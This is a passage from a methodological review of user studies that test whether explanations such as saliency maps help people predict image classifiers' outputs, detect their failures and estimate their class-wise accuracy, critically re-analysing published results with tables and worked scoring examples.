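3. They see curves with the highlighted stretch left blank, and draw a line through it that would make the AI answer A, or one that would make it answer B.

The drawing task serves the same purpose for curves as the marking task did for letter strings. Asking people to mark the important part of a curve would not be useful here, because the heat map already shows them where it is. The table shows what to expect from people who predict the ordinary curves well.

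| What the person has learned | Answers when the rules disagree | Lines drawn for class A | Description in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, but not how to express it | Follow the peak or valley | Peaks | Wrong or missing |
| Another rule that usually agrees with it | Follow the other rule | Fit the other rule | Fits the other rule |
| How to respond to the pattern, without knowing what it is | Follow the peak or valley | No consistent shape | Wrong or missing |

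Researchers should ask people about the rule after they have made their predictions. Baer and colleagues suggest asking people to think aloud as they work, which could reveal how they reach their answers but might also change what they learn. Shanks and St. John report an experiment in which people seemed aware of 18% of the relationships they had been shown when researchers asked only at the end, and 77% when researchers had also asked during learning. Researchers who want people to think aloud would be safer using a separate group for it.

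A confidence rating for each prediction would also help identify people in the last row of the table. Dienes and Berry suggest two signs that people are unaware of what they know: they do better than chance when they say they are guessing, or their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

The experiment would need a fairly large sample, because the people of interest are a minority. In the original study, they were 11 of the 51 people with fully correct maps. At that rate, 200 participants with fully correct maps would include about 43 of them.

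## Images: predicting the output and finding what the model relies on

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the heat map showed people which stretch of a curve mattered, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak there meant class A. Saliency maps on photographs leave people even more to work out, because a small patch of a photograph has many features. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the classifier may be responding to the ear's shape, its colour, the texture of the fur or the edge against the sky.

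As with the bird photographs, researchers have to define features before they can ask about them, and participants can often predict the output just by naming the object they see.

Researchers have adapted their tests by offering fewer answers, using unfamiliar categories, training deliberately biased models, and asking people to choose between explanations or between models. These changes make the tests easier to run and score, but some also change what a good score means.

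### Predicting what a network will detect

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. The network could detect 20 kinds of object, but the study used only these two because pilot participants got confused when the object kept changing.

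Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar ones with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the test photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels.

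People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Confidence was about the same in all groups.

Both scores are lower than the 71% that someone would have got by always answering "the network will detect it". The test had six correct detections, four false alarms and four misses, so that answer was right for ten of the 14 photographs. Participants could have picked it up from the examples, since nine of every 12 were detections. Instead, they seem to have assumed that the network would usually be right. They predicted a correct result 67.3% of the time, but the network was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs.

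The maps had a much larger effect on what people said the network was using. Of the features named by people who saw maps, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. This shows that the maps directed people's attention, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people were right because they had no separate record of which features the network used. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead people to neglect properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect the whole image and so have no location to highlight.

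### The same test on three classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, got clearer results by running the same prediction test on three two-label classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, some groups saw saliency maps, one group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier, showing what stands out to the eye. The test images had no maps, but participants could look back at the five images they had just studied, so the test relied less on memory than Hase and Bansal's did.

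The three classifiers stood for three uses of an explanation:

- Finding a bias: the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Learning an unfamiliar strategy: the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people could not easily separate by shape.
- Understanding failures: the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The animal images were balanced so that the classifier was right on half of them, which means a participant who just named the animal would score 50%. The leaf images didn't need this balancing because few participants would know the families. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests, with about 30 people in each group. Bold marks results significantly better than those without maps.

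| Maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
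| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Maps clearly helped people predict the biased classifier's output. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs over large regions, raised accuracy by about 21 points. Maps also helped with leaves, but the methods differed too little there to rank them. None of the methods helped with foxes.

Colin and colleagues summarise each method with a ratio:

utility = accuracy with maps ÷ accuracy without maps

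Grad-CAM scores 1.34 on huskies and wolves and 1.10 on leaves. These ratios are hard to compare because people correctly predicted the leaf classifier's output 75% of the time without maps, so the highest possible score on leaves is 1.33. Differences in percentage points, reported with the starting accuracy, are easier to interpret.

To explain the failure with foxes, Colin and colleagues distinguish between where a classifier looks and what it uses there. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the location is almost enough to infer the rule. When it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether pointed or round ears count toward a given class. Colin and colleagues used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions for the two classes in each pair. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions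 were very similar for every method. Neither the complexity of the maps nor a standard measure of their correctness explained the failure.

This account is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, and the pairs differed in other ways. The researchers had picked the foxes because the classifier got so many wrong, and its mistakes may have followed no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples. People without maps improved on the leaves from 70.1% in the first test to 78.6% in the third, but on the foxes they scored 58.8% both times. A stronger test would keep the fox classifier and add information the maps leave out, such as which ear shape pushes the output towards "kit fox".

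### Picking one explanation out of four

Another way to stop people from answering by recognition is to hide the class names. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this in *HIVE*, in 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly using a classifier of 200 bird species. In their "distinction" task, participants saw a photograph and four possible predictions, each with its explanation but without the species name. They chose the prediction they thought was correct. For two kinds of heat map, they also chose the prediction they thought the model had made, which is forward simulation with four answers. Guessing would score 25% on either question.

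| Heat maps for birds | Model right: correct species | Model right: model's choice | Model wrong: correct species | Model wrong: model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 69.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 50.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% |

When the model is right, its prediction is also the correct species, so a good score doesn't show whether people learned about the bird or the model. When the model was wrong, more than half of the answers given with Grad-CAM identified the model's choice, but people did no better than chance at identifying the correct species. People therefore learned something about the model from the maps, but the maps didn't help them correct it. A study that asked only for the correct species would have missed this difference.

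BagNet's results mainly show how well participants could read its heat maps. BagNet makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants only had to find the strongest of the four maps, but the maps often looked too similar to tell apart.

The "agreement" task in the same project showed people one prediction with its explanation and asked whether they thought the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. This task measures how convincing explanations are, and being convincing is a drawback when the prediction is wrong. Participants also rated their own understanding of the method, averaging 3.8 (just below "good") after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores.

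Kim and colleagues also tested two models that compare parts of a photograph with stored image patches. One of them, ProtoTree, had 511 decision points. This overwhelmed pilot participants, so people in the main study made only the last two decisions. They chose the correct species 33.8% of the time on photographs the model had classified correctly. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying some explanations makes comparisons unfair, since complexity is a real drawback of an explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the study hid the strength of each match and sorted the patches by class, which is not how many such models reach a decision. Both objections seem right, so the result applies only to the redesigned explanations. The study also found that ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's own judgements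 of how similar the patches were, which simplification can't account for.

In some recent tests, people name the object from the explanation. Bilgiç and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, had 200 people guess the class, with "None of them" as an option. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heat map beside a copy of the image with parts hidden, and answered "What is this object?" Such tests measure whether the highlighted region is recognisable, so a map that covers a whole husky would score very well even if the classifier had used only the snow.

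### Finding what the model relies on

Researchers can establish which features a model relies on by training the model themselves. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the concept-based method TCAV, did this with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions printed on them. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was unreliable. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. Accuracy stayed high if the network had relied on the picture and fell if it had relied on the caption.

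Fifty people looked at saliency maps for these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They rated the correct one as more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. TCAV's own scores closely matched the correct answers, but participants never saw them, so the experiment is evidence against those saliency maps but doesn't show whether people understand concept scores.

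The result also complicates the distinction between where and what, because a map can fail to convey even the location. The picture and the caption were in different places, so seeing which one the network relied on should have been enough. But the maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which tend to scatter importance over many small points, and people may not have been able to tell which area had more.

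Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, built a harder version of this test with invented animals, so participants could not answer from experience. A "Peeky" and a "Stretchy" are each made of eight blocks and differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. The researchers could change the legs, colour, block shape, posture and background separately. They trained a classifier on images in which colour and block shape also tended to go with one animal. Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

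The researchers tested three kinds of explanation, each using the same number of images. The simplest was a grid of 50 animals sorted by the classifier's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The second showed counterfactuals, in which an animal changed gradually as the classifier's score rose. The third highlighted regions that matched concepts found automatically inside the network. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

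| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid of examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the plain grid overall. They helped people notice the legs and the colour but misled some about the background, which changed very slightly along with everything else. Twelve people said they had noticed this change and took it to mean that the background mattered.

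People who saw the concept explanations did worse than chance. More than 80% of them thought the background was relevant, while fewer than half thought the legs were. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but colour, shape and posture occupy the same pixels, so the highlighting could not separate them. The researchers also dropped more people from this group for confused written answers (21 of 80, against nine of 80 in the grid group), which should have raised its score, if anything.

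People who saw the counterfactuals got 84.5% right, but the comparison with the grid shows that people could achieve most of this accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone. Without that comparison, the counterfactuals would have looked like a success. Some people in every group missed that colour mattered because they looked for a rule without exceptions. One reasoned that if colour mattered, all animals of one kind would have the same colour.

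The answer key itself involved a choice. Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and recorded the effect on the classifier:

| Attribute changed | How often the label flipped | Variation in the score that the change explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

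Bending the animal flipped the label almost as often as changing the block shape did. Posture still counts as irrelevant in the answer key because its effect had no consistent direction. That rule is sensible, but the question "How relevant is posture for the system?" doesn't convey it. Asking whether an attribute pushes the classifier towards one animal would fit the answer key better.

With real photographs, a pair of models can serve much the same purpose. A conservation group could train one bird classifier on photographs in which gulls always appear over water, and another on photographs with mixed backgrounds. The group could confirm the difference by moving birds onto new backgrounds, then ask reviewers which classifier relies on the water. Believing that all image classifiers use the background would not help reviewers choose. *DEXTER* (2025) trained a classifier with and without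 a gender bias, but its 100 participants only rated, from 1 to 5, how well a written report reflected the presence or absence of bias. Asking them to identify the biased classifier from the reports would have given a checkable answer.

Asking people whether a model is good enough to use is a poor test of how well they understand it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

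### Choosing the better model

In a model selection task, participants compare two or more models and say which is more accurate. Developers make this choice in practice, and the answer is easy to check, but people can reach the right answer in different ways.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correctly labelled photographs, and the other from photographs of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains or buses. Participants with some machine-learning experience studied 32 examples with both models' outputs, then said which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new photographs.

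Some participants saw no maps, some saw maps only on the examples, and others saw them during the test as well. The maps came from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial "oracle". The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules so that, in this task, the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right answer. The oracle maps did not describe how the models worked.

People without maps were right 67.8% of the time. Those who had the oracle maps during the test were right 75.6% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. With SmoothGrad maps during the test, accuracy was only 48.9%, which narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for a significant drop. The study had only 42 usable participants in seven groups, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of ten percentage points. The oracle result is still informative because those maps contained the answer,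 so anyone who had worked out how to read them could have answered every question correctly.

Im and colleagues conclude that explanations nevertheless helped people describe the models, but their results only partly support this. In the model selection task, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real saliency maps. These numbers are too small to establish a benefit, and people with real maps did not mention cars more often than people without maps.

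In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants saw five images on which three classifiers had made identical decisions, so they could not use the outputs to tell the classifiers apart. They also saw an explanation from each classifier, and had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on other images. The classifiers' true accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. The 60 participants, none of whom had worked on explainable AI, did the task twice. Between the two attempts, a third of them discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, a third talked to a general chatbot, and the rest reread the explanation for 15 minutes.

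| Activity between the two tests | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to EMCEE | 46% | 67% |
| Talking to the general chatbot | 46% | 54% |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% |

These are averages over four explanation methods, with five people for each combination of method and activity. The method affected accuracy more than the conversation did. Before talking to anyone, people chose correctly about 79% of the time with Grad-CAM and 21% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 33% for guessing.

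The choice of images limits what we can conclude from these scores. Zhang and colleagues openly selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, meaning ones that highlighted distinctive parts of the object and avoided irrelevant areas. They wanted to test whether people could use an explanation when it contained the answer. But participants could succeed by always choosing the map that looked most sensible, and for other images an inaccurate classifier can also have a sensible map. The study is therefore good evidence that conversation helped people read the explanations, but weak evidence that it helped them understand the classifiers.

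Zhang and colleagues decided against a prediction task because people can classify ordinary images without help. This objection is fair for images the classifier gets right. Colin and colleagues largely avoided the problem by including as many errors as correct outputs.

### Predicting and making changes

Counterfactual simulation suits images well, because a researcher can blur or cover part of a photograph without naming a feature. In their second task, Im and colleagues blurred a randomly placed rectangle, 60% as wide and 60% as high as the photograph, and asked people whether the model's output would change. People scored 56.9% without maps and 68.1% when shown oracle maps during the test, a difference that was again not significant.

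The written descriptions were worse with maps. Five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring never changed the output when the model had originally found no train or bus. Only three of the 24 people with real saliency maps mentioned this, and some wrote about viewing angles or streaks of colour instead. The maps may have drawn attention to details of single photographs and away from a simple pattern across them. But noticing the pattern wasn't enough to score well. People without maps averaged well below the 75% or so that someone would have scored by applying the pattern and guessing the rest, if about half of the original outputs were negative.

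*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) used a finer version of the task, in which people predicted the classifier's score when only certain patches of a photograph were visible. Researchers can also test how well people understand a single unit inside a network. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people rated on a three-level scale how strongly a unit would respond to parts of an image. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two units, one for bare branches and one for water, which suggests that testing a whole network this way would be hard.

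In a manipulation task, people are given a target image and have to find the inputs that produce it, the reverse of predicting the output. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used models that draw a picture from five numbers. Participants used sliders to adjust these numbers and try to match a target picture. With simple shapes, they completed 75% of the targets when each slider controlled one clear property, such as size or position, but only 15% when the sliders mixed several properties together.

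An easier task, guessing whether one hidden slider was low, medium or high, did not reliably distinguish the two models. With wavy lines instead of shapes, people scored higher on the tangled model (81% against 65%). Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye without trying to learn what the slider did. The reconstruction task made that strategy much less effective, although people could still make some progress by trial and error.

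### Which task supports which claim

Papers often say that a saliency map "helps users understand the model". Each of the more specific claims below needs its own test.

| Claim about the explanation | Suitable task | What to control |
|---|---|---|
| It helps people anticipate the classifier's labels | Forward simulation on new images without explanations | Include as many errors as correct outputs, and check what constant answers would score |
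| It shows which class the model chose | Picking the model's choice from several explanations | Hide class names, and include images the model got wrong |
| It helps people find the right answer | Picking the correct prediction from several | Score images the model got wrong separately |
| It reveals what the model relies on, including a bias | Feature-importance question | Train the model with a known bias, or change one attribute at a time |
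| It helps people choose a model | Model selection | Don't select images for how sensible their maps look |
| It shows how blurring or covering part of an image affects the output | Counterfactual simulation | Balance changed and unchanged outputs |
| It lets people control what a model produces | Manipulation task | Limit time or attempts |
| It warns people when the model will be wrong | Failure prediction, or class-wise accuracy estimates for whole categories | Use cases whose difficulty isn't obvious from the image |

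For most of these claims, the comparison group should see the same images and outputs without the explanation.

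## Predicting failures and estimating accuracy class by class

Someone who has worked out that a bird classifier relies on water still has to judge whether it will classify a given photograph correctly. It may well misclassify a gull in a field but probably won't misclassify one over the sea. Failure prediction tests this judgement on single cases, and class-wise accuracy estimates test it on whole categories, such as all gulls.

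### Three questions with the same name

Suppose the classifier labels the gull in the field a crow. A researcher who wants to test failure prediction could ask any of three questions about the photograph:

- Will the model be wrong? Participants see the photograph and answer yes or no.
- What wrong label will it give? Participants learn that the model got this photograph wrong, and pick the label.
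- What label will it give? Participants predict the output without knowing whether it is correct, and the researcher scores only the photographs that the model got wrong. This is how Rong and colleagues define failure prediction.

Telling people about the error makes the label easier to guess, because they can rule out "gull". People who don't know about the error will mostly answer "gull" and be wrong.

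With only two labels, these differences nearly disappear. If a model was wrong about an applicant who repaid a loan, it must have predicted that they wouldn't repay, so asking people which wrong label it predicted is pointless. Anyone who knows the correct label and predicts the model's output has also predicted whether the model will be wrong.

Some studies show participants the model's answer and then ask whether it is correct. This is error detection, and people can often do it without knowing anything about the model. For example, anyone who recognises a gull in a photo can tell that the model's answer "crow" is wrong.

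### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20 of 100 photographs. Someone who always answers "right" scores 80% without identifying a single error. Two rates separate this habit from real knowledge:

hit rate = errors the person predicts ÷ all errors

false-alarm rate = correct outputs the person expects to be wrong ÷ all correct outputs

Subtracting the second from the first gives a simple sensitivity score. Psychologists often use a related one:

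d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On either score, 0 means the person can't tell errors from correct outputs.

| Participant | Errors predicted (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Accuracy | Hit rate − false-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "right" | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 points | – |
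| Answers "wrong" at random a fifth of the time | 4 | 16 | 68% | 0 points | 0 |
| Knows some weaknesses, rarely says "wrong" | 12 | 16 | 76% | 40 points | 1.09 |
| Knows some weaknesses, often says "wrong" | 16 | 32 | 64% | 40 points | 1.09 |

The two people who know something about the model both have lower accuracy than the person who always answers "right". They are equally good at telling errors from correct outputs and differ only in how readily they say "wrong". If a missed error does serious harm and checking a photograph by hand takes little effort, the more suspicious person is more useful. d′ is undefined when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so the simple difference is more practical when some participants always give the same answer.

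Even with a balanced set of items, the two rates are worth reporting, because accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of mistake people make.

### Predicting when a question-answering model will fail

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked some people to predict whether a model would be right and others to predict its answer. The model, nicknamed Vicki, answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Its regular weaknesses included counting badly, responding only to the first few words of a question, and naming the main colour of a picture when asked about the colour of a small object.

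Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What time is it?", paired with 100 photographs. The first 50 were for training and the other 50 for the test. Some workers got feedback after every training item. Some also saw one of three explanations: a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, which didn't name the answers; maps of the parts of the photograph and the words that Vicki weighted most; or Grad-CAM maps.

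| | Will Vicki be right? | What will Vicki answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same response to everything | 58.3% (always "right") | 13.4% (always "no") |
| Vicki's most common answer to each question | – | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback helped a lot, but explanations made no significant difference to either task, whether workers saw them throughout, only in training, or only in the test without prior feedback. The survey by Rong and colleagues lists feedback as having no significant effect in this study, which seems to be a mix-up with the result for explanations.

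The gain in failure prediction may be less impressive than it looks, because each worker saw only one question and could learn from feedback whether Vicki was usually right about it. Suppose Vicki was right 90% of the time on one question and 26% on another. Always answering "right" would score 58% across the two, but people who learned to answer "right" for the first question and "wrong" for the second would score 82%. They still couldn't tell which photographs Vicki would get wrong, and each person's hit rate minus false-alarm rate would be 0. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report only accuracy for this task. The results for predicting Vicki's answers are more convincing, because people with feedback did about 20 points better than someone who knew only Vicki's most common answer to each question.

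The confidence chart also contained little information about Vicki's failures. When the researchers trained a small neural network to predict failures from Vicki's top five confidence scores, it was correct 61.4% of the time, barely better than always predicting that Vicki would be right. A network that used the scores for all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so most of the useful information in Vicki's scores was missing from the chart. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't really there.

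Experience with similar models may help more. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper about Vicki, reports that a researcher who worked on this kind of model predicted Vicki's failures with 80% accuracy on a short test without feedback, while a researcher in another area of computer vision scored 60%. This comparison is only anecdotal because it involves two people.

### Guessing the wrong label

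Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people work out what a classifier mistook an object for. Online workers saw a photograph with its correct label, were told that the classifier had mislabeled it, and tried to pick the label it had given from five options. The other four were random picks from the classifier's 1,000 labels. One group also saw five saliency maps made by three methods. Three of the maps blacked out everything except the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the photograph.

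In the first experiment, people were right 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The photographs without maps also included more of the easiest kind of error, which by a rough calculation accounts for about two points of the eight-point drop. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy fell slightly more, from 73% without maps to 63% with them.

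Shen and Huang sorted the errors by their apparent cause. The table shows the results of the second experiment, with significant differences in bold.

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the photograph | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused things that look alike | 112 | 84% | **66%** |
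| It went by the scene, such as "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one | 18 | 59% | **41%** |
| The "correct" label was itself doubtful | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All | 200 | 73% | **63%** |

Confusions between things that look alike account for nearly all of the overall drop. People without maps may have picked the label that most resembled the object, while the blacked-out maps may have drawn attention away from its overall appearance. Since the other options were random, the closest match would usually have been the right answer. People could therefore do well without knowing anything about the classifier, and a drop in their scores doesn't necessarily mean they understood it less. Using wrong options that also resemble the object would make the test more informative.

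Shen and Huang suggest other reasons, including that the maps may describe the classifier poorly when it fails. They add that showing all the maps together could have hidden a benefit from one of them. Workers also had no chance to study the classifier's other outputs, so the experiment tested whether maps explain single errors, not whether they help people learn what kinds of error the classifier makes. Colin and colleagues did let people study examples first, but maps still didn't help with their error-prone fox classifier.

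Explanations can also make errors look more reasonable. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that participants rated a classifier's mistakes as more correct when they saw explanations based on similar examples. An explanation with this effect would lower the hit rate in an error-detection test, even if people found it clear and helpful.

### Estimating accuracy for each class

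Suppose a bird classifier's true accuracy is 95% on gulls, 80% on owls and 50% on sandpipers, and three reviewers give their estimates.

| | Gulls | Owls | Sandpipers | Average estimate | Mean error, ignoring direction | Mean error, counting direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95 | 80 | 50 | 75 | – | – | – |
| Ana | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 16.7 | 0 | None |
| Ben | 85 | 70 | 40 | 65 | 10 | −10 | Correct |
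| Chloe | 50 | 80 | 95 | 75 | 30 | 0 | Reversed |

Ana knows how accurate the model is overall but not which classes it is least accurate on. Ben underestimates its accuracy on every class, but he would correctly send the sandpipers to be checked by hand. Chloe would send the gulls instead. If researchers let overestimates and underestimates cancel out, Ana and Chloe both get a perfect score. It is better to report separately the size of the errors, their direction, and how well each person ranks the classes by accuracy.

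*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) used this task to study first impressions. The study's system searched 30 cooking videos for actions, objects and places. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. Four rules depended on things the system detected well, such as carrots, and four on things it detected badly, such as pineapple. The ninth was an attention check.

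About half of the 110 students in the analysis saw the system's strengths first, and the others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the relevant parts of the video, the three most likely combinations of action, object and place, and the system's confidence in each item it detected.

Afterwards, students used sliders from 0 to 100% to estimate how accurately the system detected various items, and marked their confidence in each estimate as low or high. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), a shorter report on the same experiment, describes nine items: four strengths, each with a true accuracy above 92%, and five weaknesses.

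Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the strengths significantly more than the others did, and were less confident about those estimates. The order made no significant difference to estimates for the weaknesses. Explanations made no significant difference to either set of estimates. But the students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the kitchen rules. Nourani and colleagues think the others had come to rely on the system too much.

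They conclude that seeing strengths first gives people a better picture of what a system does well. Alternatively, a good first impression may simply have led students to give higher estimates. When the true figure is above 92%, almost any mistake is an underestimate, so higher estimates will usually look more accurate. A general rise should also have made the estimates for weaknesses less accurate. The experiment found no significant sign of this, but may have been too small to detect it. A better test would compare each student's average estimate for strengths with their average for weaknesses, since raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the two.

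The answer key is also debatable. The researchers took the correct answer to be the share of the system's matched videos that contained the item. Suppose the system matches ten of the 30 videos to "pineapple", six of them correctly, and misses two others that contain pineapple. Its accuracy is 60% by this key, 75% as the share of pineapple videos it found, and 80% as the share of correct decisions on all 30 videos. A student asked how accurately the system detects pineapple could reasonably have any of these in mind. The researchers suspect that the groups didn't differ on the weaknesses because students overlooked many of the videos the system missed.

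The same students also predicted whether the system would match 12 video frames to given searches. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, but explanations made them significantly more confident.

### Tables, text and language models

A person can predict a model's output by knowing only the model, but to predict its failures they also need to know the correct answer, or at least which cases the model often gets wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, predicting the model's prices well didn't make people better at correcting its big mistake. Chen and colleagues describe how an explanation can help people use what they already know. If it shows that a model predicted reoffending because of someone's education, a person who believes education makes reoffending less likely has reason to think the model is wrong.

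This requirement makes failure prediction harder to use with tabular data. Most people can see that a bird is a gull, but nobody can tell from a record whether an applicant will repay a loan. If 100 applicants have identical records and 80 repay, a model that predicts repayment for all of them will be wrong about 20, and no participant could identify which 20.

Class-wise estimates don't have this problem. A model that predicts repayment has only two classes, but researchers could ask about groups instead, such as self-employed applicants. Someone can know that the model is wrong about a fifth of these applicants without knowing which ones, so the lack of such studies with tabular data in the survey by Rong and colleagues probably reflects custom more than difficulty.

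When the output is a number, researchers also have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, focuses on unusually large errors in sales forecasts. Its explanations helped researchers and practitioners understand why these errors occurred, but didn't change their trust or confidence in the model. The thesis tests whether people understand the causes of failure, which yes-or-no predictions of failure don't measure.

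Several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover other kinds of data, but most of them test error detection. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* asked people to spot errors in recommendations to groups. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's statements about data on sequences of events. Incorrect statements tended to seem less accurate with citations than with program code or no explanation. Hong and Roth asked people to predict a language model's answers, but not whether those answers would be right.

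In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether a language model's answers to university entrance questions in maths, physics and chemistry were correct. The questions were meant to be too hard for participants to solve. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The table converts the published results into hit and false-alarm rates, where a hit means rejecting a wrong answer.

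| Shown with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 6.2 points | 0.16 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 46.0% | 25.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 |
| A summary of that text | 49.0% | 34.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53.1% | 32.3% | 20.8 points | 0.54 |

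Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. These scores don't support that conclusion, because people did equally well with the full reasoning text. The full text helped them accept correct answers but barely changed how many wrong ones they rejected, whereas the two-sided arguments helped with both. The two-sided arguments may still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. But with 25 people in each group, comparing two groups' differences has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the study can't establish a ranking.

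The reasoning text seems to have contained some useful clues. People who found it unhelpful accepted only 36% of the answers, while those who found it helpful accepted 87%. The first group's judgements were also correct more often (67% against 56%). Some people in that group may have noticed poor reasoning and rightly concluded that the answer was wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a larger benefit on questions from a law-school admission test. The model was right 60% of the time, but people who saw only its answers got 48.5% of the questions right, worse than if they had always accepted its answer. With explanations written by a language model, they got 72.5% right. They agreed with more of the model's correct answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when the model was wrong (47.5%, up from 27.5%). These last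 two figures combine spotting an error with solving the problem, so they can't be used as hit rates.

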